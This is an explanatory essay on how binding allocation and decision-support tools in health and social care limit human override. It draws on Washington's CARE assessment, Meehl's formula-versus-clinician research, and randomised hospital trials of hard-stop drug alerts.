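# When Assessors Cannot Override the Software: Human Judgement under Binding Decision Tools in Health and Social Care

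## How a binding allocation tool works and where human judgement can enter

A binding allocation tool is software that turns an assessment of a person into a level of care, a budget, a priority or a place in a queue. The professional using it may not change the result, or may change it only in listed circumstances. Care agencies, hospitals and insurers use such tools to share out home care, residential places and other support. An assessor, such as a nurse, social worker or call handler, gathers information about the applicant and enters it. Some agencies use allocation tools that are not binding, and let staff depart from the result whenever they see reason to.

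In writing on artificial intelligence, a "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in an automated decision. An assessor with a binding tool is an unusual example because she meets the applicant and supplies most of the software's input, but cannot decide the outcome. How much her judgement affects the outcome depends on the steps between the interview and the final decision.

### From the interview to the appeal

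Washington State has put most of these steps into its published regulations, so an outsider can follow an assessment from start to finish. The state's tool is called CARE (Comprehensive Assessment Reporting Evaluation). Under the Washington Administrative Code's *Long-Term Care Services* chapter, staff of the Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS) interview each applicant in person, usually at home, and repeat the assessment at least every twelve months. They also ask caregivers, relatives and others how the person manages activities of daily living (basic tasks such as eating and personal hygiene).

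The assessor then codes what she has learned. For the cognitive part she records, among other things, how well the applicant makes decisions, how well other people understand him and whether he has trouble with recent memory. The test for memory is fairly firm, since she looks for evidence of short-term loss or checks whether he fails to recall at least one of three words. Decision-making leaves more room for judgement, because she has to choose between codes such as "difficulty in new situations" and "poor decisions/unaware of consequences", and two conscientious assessors could choose differently after the same interview.

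The remaining steps are arithmetic. A problem in one of those three areas gives a cognitive score of 1, and problems in two give a 2. More severe codes raise the score to a maximum of 6. A person scores 6 if they are comatose, or if they make few or no decisions and depend totally on others for eating. CARE combines this score with clinical complexity, mood and behaviour, and a score for activities of daily living. Some facts count only in combination with others. For example, insulin-dependent diabetes makes a person "clinically complex" only if the daily-living score is above 14.

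The software places the person in one of seventeen groups, and the department has assigned each group a base number of home-care hours or, for residential care, a daily rate. For home care, the Washington Administrative Code's *How does CARE use criteria to place me in a classification group* sets the order in which the software checks the groups, from those with the most hours to those with the fewest. In the residential chart that Washington DSHS publishes, a single point on the daily-living score can change a person's band. Someone with no qualifying behaviour problem and no clinical complexity is placed in the medium band with a score of 9 and in the high band with a score of 10.

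Under the Washington Administrative Code, the hours the tool calculates for home care, after some adjustments, are the maximum for the plan of care. Staff still use judgement within that maximum, because they must weigh cost effectiveness, health and safety, and programme limits when they decide how the person may use the hours. The Code's *What if I disagree with the result of the CARE assessment* (2005) requires the department to tell applicants in writing that they may contest the result and how to ask for a hearing.

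Japan adds a second human step after the computer scores the applicant. An investigator visits the applicant at home, and Hayashida (2011) describes a questionnaire of 79 standard items, 74 of which the official computer program analyses. The program's output supports only a "first judgment". According to the Tokyo Metropolitan Government, a committee of specialists in public health, medical care and social welfare then makes a second judgment with the help of a doctor's written opinion, before the municipal office sends its notice. Every case therefore gets a human decision after the score, but from people who did not interview the applicant.

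### Advice and allocation

Clinical decision support differs from an allocation tool such as CARE, though hospital software that warns a doctor about a drug can look much like CARE on the screen. Clinical decision support advises on what treatment would be good for one patient. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* describes a typical system in two Riyadh hospitals. Rule-based software links a patient's health and pharmacy records with medical knowledge and generates a message about that case, for example that a dose is out of range. An allocation tool rations a limited supply, so an extra hour for one applicant leaves less for others.

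A mistake is harder to define in an allocation tool than in a dose warning. If a dose warning is wrong, the patient's chart or later course may expose the error. But a chart cannot settle whether a given score should entitle someone to ten hours of help a week or fourteen, because the figure depends partly on how much a legislature has chosen to spend. Even when an assessor knows that the tool has missed something about the man she is interviewing, she cannot learn from the interview who would go without if she raised his award.

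The distinction is not sharp, since hospitals ration too. *Interventions to improve appropriateness of laboratory testing in the intensive care unit*, a review, treats prompts that block a test order as partly a form of gatekeeping and dismissible prompts as potentially educational. Evidence from hospitals is relevant to how people react to a blocked screen, but less directly relevant to whether an assessor should have the power to spend a shared budget.

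### Five degrees of constraint

An agency can give its staff complete freedom, none, or something in between. The least restrictive tools offer advice that the user can ignore without doing anything further. The laboratory-testing review describes an example from Aloisio and colleagues involving procalcitonin, a blood marker that doctors follow in severe infections. Clinicians tended to keep ordering the test out of habit, so the team set the ordering system to show a notification once a patient's level had fallen by 80 per cent.

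A soft stop is a warning that the user can dismiss, sometimes after giving a reason. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* describes soft stops on orders for spinal scans, where a physician whose order falls outside the guideline can go ahead but has to explain why. Clinicians often dismiss such warnings. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding by van der Sijs and colleagues that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. Many such alerts have no clinical relevance, so these overrides were not necessarily mistakes.

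A hard stop blocks the user until they change the order or get outside approval. After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, one administrator interviewed for *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* said that alerts in the record system meant prescribers "cannot prescribe for more than that". Usage varies, and the study itself uses "hard stop" for any alert that requires a response, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone whether the user can bypass the alert.

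An exception route gives someone other than the assessor the power to depart from the tool's result. In Washington, for example, the Washington Administrative Code (2005) lets the department approve more home care hours than CARE has made available. The strictest arrangement allows no override, as in Australia. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the ombudsman's finding that assessors there have no legal authority to replace the aged-care tool's decisions.

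For all five, an override is a decision by an authorised person that replaces the tool's result in one case. Under free advice or a soft stop, the user has this authority. Under a binding tool, the user either cannot override the result or can do so only in listed circumstances.

### A case at 49 points

An invented example shows how much depends on the route. A form has three items, for daily tasks, mobility and memory, and an applicant scores 20, 18 and 11. The total is 49, and the higher level of care starts at 50. During the visit his daughter tells the assessor that he leaves the house at night and that she has twice found him in the road. No item asks about wandering. The rule is simply

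20 + 18 + 11 = 49 < 50,

and since wandering is not a term in the sum, the answer is 49 whether he wanders every night or never.

Psychologists use the term "broken-leg case" for a case with a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Whether this applicant is one depends on how rare night-time wandering is. Letting a human step in is a sensible remedy if one applicant in a thousand wanders at night, but if one in ten does, the form has a gap and the agency would do better to add an item. Designers can do this, as Washington's admission rule for specialised dementia care lists both wandering and disturbing the household at night among the behaviours that count.

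The applicant could still reach the higher level in four ways.

| Route | What changes | Who holds the power | What the file shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring an item | An answer: memory goes from 11 to 12, and the total becomes 50 | The assessor | An ordinary total of 50; the old answer survives only if the software keeps earlier versions |
| Override | The level; the total stays at 49 | Whomever the agency has authorised, perhaps the assessor or her manager | The 49, the higher level and, if the agency demands them, a name and a reason |
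| Exception route | The level or the hours; the total stays at 49 | A committee or senior official, on request | The request, its grounds and the decision |
| Appeal | The decision under challenge | A hearing officer or tribunal, once the applicant objects | The evidence, the arguments and a ruling |

Rescoring is the quickest option and the hardest to interpret. If the assessor reconsiders the memory questions and concludes that 12 was the right answer, she has corrected an error. If she still believes the answer is 11 but enters 12 to get him over the threshold, she has made an input adjustment, which is a change to the answers, measurements or treatment fed into a tool in order to change its result. She enters the same number in both cases. Washington allows staff to modify an assessment without a new interview when they have miscoded something or need to clarify a code. The department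 must then send the person a Planned Action Notice, even if his benefits stay the same. The notice records the change but cannot establish why the assessor made it.

An override preserves more information than an input adjustment. After an override, a researcher can find and count the applicants who scored 49 but received the higher level, with "wanders at night" recorded as the reason. After an input adjustment, the file shows the applicant's memory as slightly worse than it is and gives no sign that the form lacks an item for wandering at night.

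Exception routes also leave the honest 49 unchanged, but they take time and need another person's consent. In Washington, the applicant may ask his case manager or field office, orally or in writing, for more hours than CARE has authorised. If the field office agrees, it forwards the request to a committee in Olympia, the state capital, for a final decision. If it refuses, he can ask headquarters to review the request. The criteria in the Washington Administrative Code's *WAC 388-440-0001* include a serious risk that the person will end up in an institution, which the night-time wanderer might well meet. State benefit offices work under the same rule. Under their manual, Washington DSHS's *Exception to Rule*, staff must submit every request through a dedicated computer screen and cite the exact rule at issue, which leaves a far better record than changing an answer does.

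Yet under the same regulation, clients can't get a fair hearing over exception decisions and can only file a complaint. The Washington Administrative Code does allow a hearing when the department cuts extra hours that a client already receives by exception and the cut lowers the client's total hours, but not when a first request is denied.

Only the applicant can appeal, and the assessor can at most give evidence. If the hearing officer has to apply the same scoring rules, she can correct a rule that was misapplied, for example by finding that the memory item should have scored 12. But she cannot add points for wandering, because the rules give none.

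The total may stay at 49, and the file does not record why, so a researcher who has only the scores cannot distinguish between two explanations. The assessor may have trusted the software over what the daughter had told her, which would be automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice when other available information shows it to be wrong. Or she may have been certain that the result was wrong but had no permission to change it.

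### Why agencies bind assessors

Agencies have respectable reasons to accept some wrong 49s. The usual one is consistency, since two applicants with the same answers get the same level whichever assessor visits. The policy scholar Laura Davy grants this, but argues in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that consistency is not fairness, especially where the standard is hidden and people's needs fit no standard category. She draws on Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which treats discretion as a defining feature of frontline public service. On Davy's account, teachers, nurses and assessors use judgement because rules are always incomplete, resources are short and every client is different. Her objection is strong in the case of the man who wanders at night, but weaker against an agency whose assessors would otherwise award different hours to identical people. In any case,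 the tool makes results consistent only after the assessor has chosen her codes.

Costs are controlled through the table that links groups to hours. Washington's 2009–11 budget directed savings in home care, and Washington DSHS's *Emergency Rules* (2009) reduced the base hours of all seventeen groups from 1 July 2009. Washington DSHS's *Permanent Rules* (2010) then made the reductions permanent. The same assessment answers now led to fewer hours. A legislature can save money this way only if assessors cannot restore the hours case by case.

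A published rule also provides legal certainty, because an applicant can check his own score against it and the agency can cite it when he challenges the result. Washington DSHS's *Permanent Rules* of 2004 are detailed enough to specify which tasks count as personal hygiene. Publication also lets any reader spot a mistake and raise it at a hearing. For example, the regulation for a cognitive score of 4 requires that "decisions" be rated as sometimes or rarely understood. That rating makes sense only for the item on communication, so the drafters apparently named the wrong item.

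A tool can be binding without machine learning, the technique by which software derives its own formula from past data. North Carolina's opioid limit is a number in a statute, and CARE is a set of additions and cut-offs that a person could work through by hand. Australia's health department insists that its tool is a rules-based algorithm and not AI, but Davy thinks the label doesn't matter to the ethical problems. She is right about constraint, because how tightly a tool binds depends on who has permission to change its result, and an agency can withhold that permission from users of a three-item checklist as easily as from users of a neural network. The type of tool does affect how someone can challenge a result. They can recalculate a published sum and show where it went wrong, but with a learned model, they, their assessor and the hearing officer may have nothing comparable to check.

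## What theory predicts: when overriding helps, and where judgement goes when it is barred

The case for binding assessors is older than the software. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compares two ways of making a forecast about a person: a professional weighs the facts in her head, perhaps after a case conference, or a clerk puts them through a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the professional in all of them, once a study that Meehl had first counted in the clinicians' favour was corrected.

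One study they describe, by Sarbin in 1943, compared college counsellors' predictions of how first-year students would do with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test score and school grades. The counsellors had the same two figures, plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form about each student's life, and an interview. Even with this extra information, they did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

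Wittman's 1941 study is closer to an assessor's work, because hospital staff supplied the judgements that went into the formula. She built a thirty-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many items were psychiatric impressions, some of them speculative. By the figures Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale was correct for about 81 per cent of the 343 patients, and the psychiatrists' own forecasts for about 45 per cent. The staff's impressions evidently contained useful information, but adding up the item scores gave better predictions than the staff made themselves. On this evidence, an agency should let assessors judge the items but not override the total.

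Grove and several colleagues pooled all the studies they could find on health and human behaviour, and published the full analysis in 2000. It covered 136 studies with 617 comparisons between formulas and professionals. They counted one side as more accurate only if the gap was at least as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that measure the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the professionals were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies the professionals had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. Experience and training made little difference. Grove and Meehl think it fair to credit ties to the formula, since it usually costs less.

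Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, state the finding as a "Golden Rule": given the same evidence, formulas predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts, and usually more so. That is a strong result about forecasts, but many allocation tools do not forecast anything. A parole formula can be checked against whether people reoffend, but a table that links scores to hours of care, like Washington's, contains no prediction to check.

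Grove and Meehl distinguish mechanical procedures from actuarial ones. A mechanical procedure gives the same answer whenever someone enters the same facts. An actuarial procedure is also based on counts of what happened to earlier people in the same circumstances. Every allocation tool is mechanical, but it is actuarial only if somebody has checked its groups against outcomes. Without that check, an agency can cite the research to support using consistent arithmetic, but it can't claim that its particular cut-offs beat an assessor's judgement.

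### Broken legs, real and imagined

Meehl himself raised the best objection to formulas. Suppose a sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Nobody would keep the 84 per cent estimate. The equation omits broken legs because they are too rare for a researcher to bother including. Grove and Meehl accept that the many different rare facts of this kind could together affect a sizeable group of people. A binding tool will get such cases wrong unless someone with authority overrides it.

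People see too many "broken legs", exceptional facts that seem to justify overriding the formula. Grove and Meehl argue this by arithmetic, for a forecast with two possible outcomes. The professional and the formula have the same success rate where they agree, so any overall difference must come from the cases where they disagree. If professionals were usually right in those cases, they would beat the formula overall, and the studies show that they don't.

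In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a formula gets 60 right, a clinician gets 50 right, and they disagree about 20. The formula must have been right in 15 of those 20 and the clinician in 5. She will remember the 5, because in those she could have saved someone from the formula's mistake. Grove and Meehl attribute this to the habit of counting hits and forgetting misses.

Their conclusion is a little too strong, though. Clinician and formula tied in almost half of the 136 studies, and in a tie the same arithmetic makes the clinician right in half of the disagreements. Grove and Meehl also point out that not every disagreement is a deliberate override. A clinician may depart from the formula because she weights the same facts less well than it does, or weights them differently from day to day. These errors could hide a smaller number of sound broken-leg decisions. If so, forbidding overrides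 would prevent the sound departures without reducing the errors, which happen when she has no formula to start from.

Grove and Meehl recommend that clinicians generally follow the formula and set a high threshold for going against it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether this works. They explain that the original example is convincing because anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast stays at home. Few facts in social care are as easy to see and interpret. The daughter's account of the man on 49 points who wanders at night is good evidence, but it is still one person's report. His wandering plausibly means he needs the higher level of care, but a door alarm might be enough. His claim to an exception is stronger than most applicants' but weaker than Professor X's.

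### A break-even rule

How high the threshold should be depends on how good the tool is. Suppose the tool gives the wrong result in a share e of cases. Staff who may override it correct a share h of its errors, and spoil a share f of the results that were right. The corrections raise the share of right results by e·h. The share of results that were right to begin with is 1 − e, so the spoiled ones lower it by (1 − e)·f. Overall,

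change in accuracy = e·h − (1 − e)·f.

Suppose a tool errs in 10 per cent of cases and staff correct half of its errors. Among 1,000 applicants, the tool gets 100 wrong and staff correct 50 of these. If they also wrongly override 5 per cent of the tool's 900 correct decisions, they add 45 errors, and accuracy rises by half a percentage point. If they wrongly override 10 per cent, they add 90 errors, and accuracy falls by 4 percentage points.

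| Per 1,000 applicants | Errors put right | Right results spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 90.0% |
| Staff spoil 5% of right results | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| Staff spoil 10% of right results | 50 | 90 | 86.0% |
| Staff spoil 5%, and 15 of their 50 attempted corrections land on another wrong level | 35 | 45 | 89.0% |

The staff in the third row are as good at spotting errors as those in the second. They do harm because the tool gives nine right results for every wrong one, which leaves them far more chances to spoil a case than to rescue one. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point,

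f = e·h / (1 − e),

which here is about 5.6 per cent. For a tool that errs in only 2 per cent of cases, staff who still catch half the errors can afford to spoil no more than about 1 per cent of the right results. With a tool that errs in 30 per cent, they can spoil 21 per cent and still break even. So a good tool calls for very selective overriding, while a bad one leaves room for clumsy staff to improve on it.

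When there are only two possible results, the rule requires more than half of all overrides to be right. In the second row of the table, 50 of the 95 overrides staff made were right, and in the third, 50 of 140 were. An agency could check this from the overridden cases alone, if it can later find out whether the staff or the tool was right. But it would learn nothing about the errors that staff did not correct. Only records from agencies that allow overrides can supply realistic values for h and f.

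Accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose that the tool's errors all leave people on too low a level and that staff only ever raise it. Call the cost of leaving someone too low L, and the cost of giving someone a level he does not need K. Overriding is then worthwhile if

e·h·L > (1 − e)·f·K.

With the figures from the third row, this becomes 50L > 90K. Overrides that lowered accuracy by four points would still do more good than harm if an unmet need were more than 1.8 times as bad as an unneeded award. An unmet need might well be that much worse for a frail person who ends up in the road at night.

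In the reverse case, the tool errs only by awarding too much, and managers may only cut awards. The policy is then worthwhile only if e·h·K > (1 − e)·f·L. At the 5 per cent rate of spoiling, that is 50K > 45L, so the policy does net harm once an unmet need (L) is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unneeded award (K). The same half-point gain in accuracy can therefore be good or bad for applicants, depending on whether overrides raise or cut awards. K is hard to estimate because, with a fixed budget, it includes whatever some other applicant loses.

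When a tool has more than two levels, as many do, an override can replace one wrong level with another. In the last row of the table, staff change 50 of the tool's 100 errors but choose the right level in only 35. Because they also make 45 correct results wrong, accuracy falls by one point instead of rising by half a point. Some of the other 15 changes may still have helped. If a person should be on level 5 and the tool assigns level 3, an override to 4 leaves him better off, while an override to 8 may waste more than the original error did. A fair test of overriding would measure how far each result is from the right level, and weight shortfalls and excesses separately.

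This assumes that someone knows the right level. If the right level is whatever the agency's table entitles a person to, then e is close to zero apart from miscoded answers, and any override is an error by definition. If it is instead the level that would keep the applicant safe at home, e could be large. An agency and its assessors may therefore agree on every fact in a case and still disagree about whether overriding would improve results. To settle the disagreement, they need a standard outside the tool, such as an independent panel that assesses the same people or a record of who later came to harm.

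### Discretion after the rule

When an agency forbids overrides, it sets h and f to zero in the formula. The formula then captures the full effect of the ban only if assessors also stop using their judgement, and researchers who study front-line public services have long doubted that they do.

The usual starting point is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which Davy uses in her defence of discretion. Lipsky argued that the decisions and routines of teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other front-line staff, and the ways they find to cope with uncertainty and pressure, in effect become public policy. What an applicant receives therefore depends on these staff as well as on the entitlement set in law.

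Lipsky's explanation starts with working conditions. Social workers train to respond to each client's needs, then face caseloads so large that they have to process people in bulk. So they develop shortcuts, which at best are fair and workable and at worst amount to favouritism and stereotyping. They also try to keep some of what they value in the job within its limits. But in his account, the same habits that let a worker help one client may lead her to manipulate another on the agency's behalf.

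According to a literature review by Chang and Brewer (2022), Lipsky considered discretion inevitable and thought it came from coping with administrative dilemmas rather than from workers' own values and preferences. If discretion comes from applying general rules to awkward cases, then replacing headstrong staff, taking away their permissions or introducing binding software leaves the cause in place. For example, if a man wanders at night and the form has no item for it, the assessor still has to write something down.

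In *Dimensions of Discretion*, Hupe (2013) compared how lawyers and other scholars use the word "discretion" and found that it has several meanings. An assessor may have no legal discretion over the level of care but a good deal of practical discretion over how she codes an answer.

### From the counter to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes Dutch agencies where software went much further. Its main example is student grants. Officials once had great freedom in deciding each application, and they sometimes used it badly. They gave one girl less than a boy would have received because she could sew her own clothes. A department head who saw an applicant arrive by car decided that he could pay for his own education.

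The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. But automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it, which left officials less room for judgement. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, staff only typed in the students' forms and the computer decided. A person looked at the case only if the student objected. Later, students began to enter their own data, and the typing jobs started to disappear too.

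Bovens and Zouridis call the first arrangement a street-level bureaucracy. They call the second a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff work through fixed templates and decision trees, and the last a system-level bureaucracy, in which nobody routinely handles individual cases. An assessor with a binding tool works in a screen-level bureaucracy. She still meets the applicant, as the old grants officials did, but the software sets the level.

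Somebody still had to decide how to define vague legal terms and turn them into instructions that a computer could follow. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the designers and legal staff who did this took over the grants officials' discretion and became the new policy makers. For instance, an administrative court later rejected the way the designers of the student grant system had turned the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm. A mistake in the software affects more people than a biased official does, because it reaches everyone the software applies to, but a court can also correct it for all of them at once.

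Their second example, traffic fines, includes a broken-leg case. Before 1990, a Dutch prosecutor could reduce a speeding fine if the driver convincingly showed that a road sign had been missing. Under the automated system that followed, a camera records the speed and a computer issues a fixed fine. Bovens and Zouridis report that this reduction is no longer possible, because the law does not allow it and the agency is not equipped to consider it. They also acknowledge that expert systems keep decisions from depending on whether an official looks out of the window and sees that an applicant came by car, and they cite research that found better legal quality in decisions made with full support from such systems.

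Their account only partly fits care assessment. They limited it to large agencies that apply detailed legal rules to thousands of similar cases, and left open whether nursing, teaching or policing would change in the same way. A camera can measure a car's speed, but no instrument can yet measure how well an old man makes decisions, so care agencies still send people to interview him. Later writing also holds that technology alters front-line discretion. *Automated discretion*, in a collection edited by Evans and Hupe, describes governments as changing the discretion of street-level staff by outsourcing tasks to information technology. It remains unclear what care assessors do with the part of the work that is still theirs.

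### Four predictions

Put together, these theories suggest four things that should happen when an agency bars its assessors from changing a result they think is wrong.

Some assessors will adjust the inputs, because the tool depends on their answers and, on Lipsky's account, workers find ways to salvage what they value. Totals should then cluster just above the cut-offs, and the extra points should come more from items that rest on impressions, such as the quality of someone's decisions, than from firm tests such as recalling three words. Clustering alone is weak evidence of adjustment, because a conscientious assessor may also double-check an applicant who falls one point short. A change in the pattern after the agency moves a cut-off or withdraws the power to override would be stronger evidence. Staff who are short of places could also change answers to lower an applicant's total.

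Others will comply in form only. Like the Dutch officials who pressed the button but were still responsible on paper, an assessor may sign a result that she has not weighed or does not believe. The agency's records would show near-total agreement with the tool, just as they would if the tool were excellent. To tell these situations apart, a researcher has to look at cases where the tool is plainly wrong, or ask the assessors what they thought.

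When an agency removes overrides, disputed cases should also move to other people. In the student grant system a human looked at an application only after an objection, and an assessor who can't act herself may tell the family to appeal, or may write to a manager on their behalf. Appeals and requests for exceptions should therefore rise, though probably not evenly. An applicant with a determined daughter is more likely to get a second look than one who lives alone and has trouble with his memory, even if his need is greater. If escalation fully replaced overrides, exceptions would go to the people the tool had served worst, whether or not they had help.

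Finally, theory predicts that agencies will lose information. Fixed templates have no place for many of the facts an assessor hears, and she has little reason to ask about night-time wandering if the answer can't change anything. This would weaken the best argument for formulas, which is that people can improve them. Grove and Meehl suggest that clinics tally a formula's hits and misses, and collect the facts that staff bring up in case conferences to build a better one. Neither is possible if nobody writes the facts down. A good test would compare the coded assessment with free-text notes or with what families say in interviews.

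Assessors can substitute one of these responses for another, so it is hard to interpret any one of them alone. An assessor who quietly adds a point to the memory score does not need to send the family to a tribunal. An agency that counted only appeals might see them fall and conclude that the tool had improved, when its assessors had merely learnt which answers to change.

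## Controlled experiments: blocked orders and advice that can be only partly changed

When an agency binds all its assessors to a decision tool on the same day, researchers have no comparison group. A randomised trial creates one by choosing at random which staff the software can block. Hospitals are convenient for such trials because their drug-ordering software can block one doctor's order and allow an identical order from a colleague.

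### A near hard stop in Philadelphia

One hospital trial put clinicians in much the same position as an assessor who cannot override the software. It concerned warfarin, which stops blood from clotting, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Prescribing software warns about many combinations, but Penn Medicine quotes Brian Strom, who led the trial, as calling this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

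The Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania already had pharmacists phone any clinician who prescribed the two drugs together. Some clinicians kept doing so, so Strom, Schinnar and Aberra (2010), in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*, tried blocking the order. The block appeared when a clinician ordered either drug for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once.

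Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, reproduce the message, which told clinicians that prescribing warfarin and the antibiotic together was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians who wanted to prescribe warfarin had to stop the antibiotic first. Those who believed the patient urgently needed the antibiotic had to ring the hospital pharmacy.

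Clinicians could also get past the block without anyone's consent by entering in the alert window that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. They gave this reason for only seven alerts, perhaps partly because the message mentions the pharmacy but not this option. The team called the block a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get past it, though the ways of doing so were deliberately inconvenient.

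The analysis covered 1,971 clinicians at two hospitals. Nearly all were resident physicians (doctors still in training) and the rest were nurse practitioners. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the researchers gave everyone a random number, ranked the list and put the first half in the group that would face the block. The other half kept the existing system of phone calls, so the trial compared a near hard stop with a call from a pharmacist. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* wrongly describes the control group as getting an easily dismissed pop-up, which would make the trial a comparison between a hard stop and a soft one.

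The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. They applied the same test in the control group to orders that would have set off the alert.

| | Near hard stop | Pharmacist's phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the group | 985 | 986 |
| Alerts shown, or that would have appeared | 194 | 148 |
| Clinicians whose orders triggered them | 55 | 45 |
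| Patients concerned | 52 | 44 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians who met the block as 88 per cent less likely to reorder, but that figure is a reduction in odds. Without the block, clinicians reordered 128 times and dropped the order 20 times, which gives odds of 6.4. With it, they reordered 83 times and dropped the order 111 times, which gives odds of about 0.75, or 88 per cent lower. The proportion of alerts that ended in a reorder roughly halved, which is still a very large effect for a pop-up.

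Only 55 clinicians met the block, so the result is based on fewer people than the 1,971 in the trial. The effect also weakened over time. Clinicians complied most in the first three months and progressively less afterwards, although the two groups still differed when the trial ended.

Compliance in this trial means only that a clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. She may have agreed that the combination was dangerous, or she may have thought the block was wrong but had no time to contest it. The reorders are ambiguous too. In the blocked group, 78 of the 83 were for warfarin, and the message had instructed clinicians to stop the antibiotic if they wanted warfarin. Some may have done so before reordering.

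### Four delayed treatments

The investigators checked each month for treatment that the block had delayed and found four cases in all. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic. Another, who was critically ill, did not receive preventive treatment with it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. The medical records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reports that none of the four patients was harmed.

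The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, and four of those patients, about one in thirteen, had a delay. Strom and Schinnar give no matching count for patients whose doctors got a phone call instead, and some of those patients may also have had delays.

The university's ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it was sure the block would work. It questioned whether the researchers could fairly leave half the clinicians without it, even though their patients would get the hospital's usual care. The board eventually approved the trial with monthly monitoring. In February 2007, after six of the planned seven months, it judged the four delays serious enough to end the trial. The hospitals then abandoned the block.

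The board had good reason to stop, but its decision doesn't establish that the block did more harm than good. The board knew of four delays, but nobody had measured the block's benefit. Strom and Schinnar say that the balance is unclear, and that finding out what harm the interaction had done would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

The delays suggest that an exception route is not enough to make a binding rule safe. These clinicians could get past the block by phoning a pharmacist in the same hospital. If the critically ill patient's infection was *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, the doctor may not even have needed to phone. Exceptions were neither rare nor hard to foresee. After the hospitals went back to phone calls, about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, according to Penn Medicine, sometimes for good reason, as with certain HIV patients. In Washington,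 getting extra home-care hours through a committee is unlikely to be quicker than phoning a pharmacist.

### An alert that clinicians could dismiss

*Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) reports an overlapping trial of a milder measure, with 1,963 clinicians. The alert warned against combining warfarin with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs, the family of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. One group got a custom-made alert that required a response, while the control group got the commercial system's passive alert, which required none.

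Clinicians gave up the order after 114 of 464 custom alerts (25 per cent) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28 per cent). The team concluded that requiring a response had no effect beyond that of the passive alert. The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 22 per cent higher with the custom alert, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 31 per cent lower to 116 per cent higher, so a modest benefit is possible. An effect as large as the near hard stop's is very unlikely.

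The difference between this trial's 25 per cent compliance and the other's 57 does not measure the effect of a hard stop, because the trials had different drug pairs and control groups. Clinicians may have had better reasons for prescribing a painkiller with warfarin than for prescribing that antibiotic with it. The fair comparisons are within each trial. The near hard stop raised compliance by 44 percentage points compared with phone calls, while the compulsory response lowered it by 3 points compared with a passive alert. This evidence gives an agency little reason to expect its assessors to think harder about a tool's result because they have to tick a box saying they have considered it.

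### Benefits, harms and workarounds elsewhere

The Philadelphia result is typical in that blocks usually change what clinicians do. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 studies and reported improvements in 88 per cent of the results on processes of care and 79 per cent of those on patients' health. The second figure needs caution because a news report on the review, TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, swaps the two percentages and later says that only half of the studies of patients' health had positive results.

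The individual gains were often worthwhile. Hospitals with hard stops saw fewer blood clots in trauma patients and fewer allergic-type reactions to drugs. Urgent-care staff detected more ankle fractures, and doctors ordered fewer unnecessary MRI scans for low back pain. A block works well in cases like these because the rule is right for nearly everyone it affects, or because the patient loses little by waiting.

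Only four of the studies compared hard stops directly with soft ones, and hard stops did better in three. In one of these, a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money than a dismissible warning. In the fourth study, on orders to renew physical restraints on patients, both kinds of alert worked better than no alert, with no difference between them. None of the four compared rates of harm, so they can show a hospital which kind of stop changes more orders, but not which is safer.

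Users found workarounds in three of the ten studies that collected their views. At one hospital, clinicians using a documentation template had to record the aim of a patient's chemotherapy before they could continue. They avoided the template, and the aim went unrecorded as often as before. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In the third, doctors thought a compulsory pain assessment added paperwork without helping them make decisions. Many clicked through it by the fastest route, even when this left inaccurate or contradictory notes in the record.

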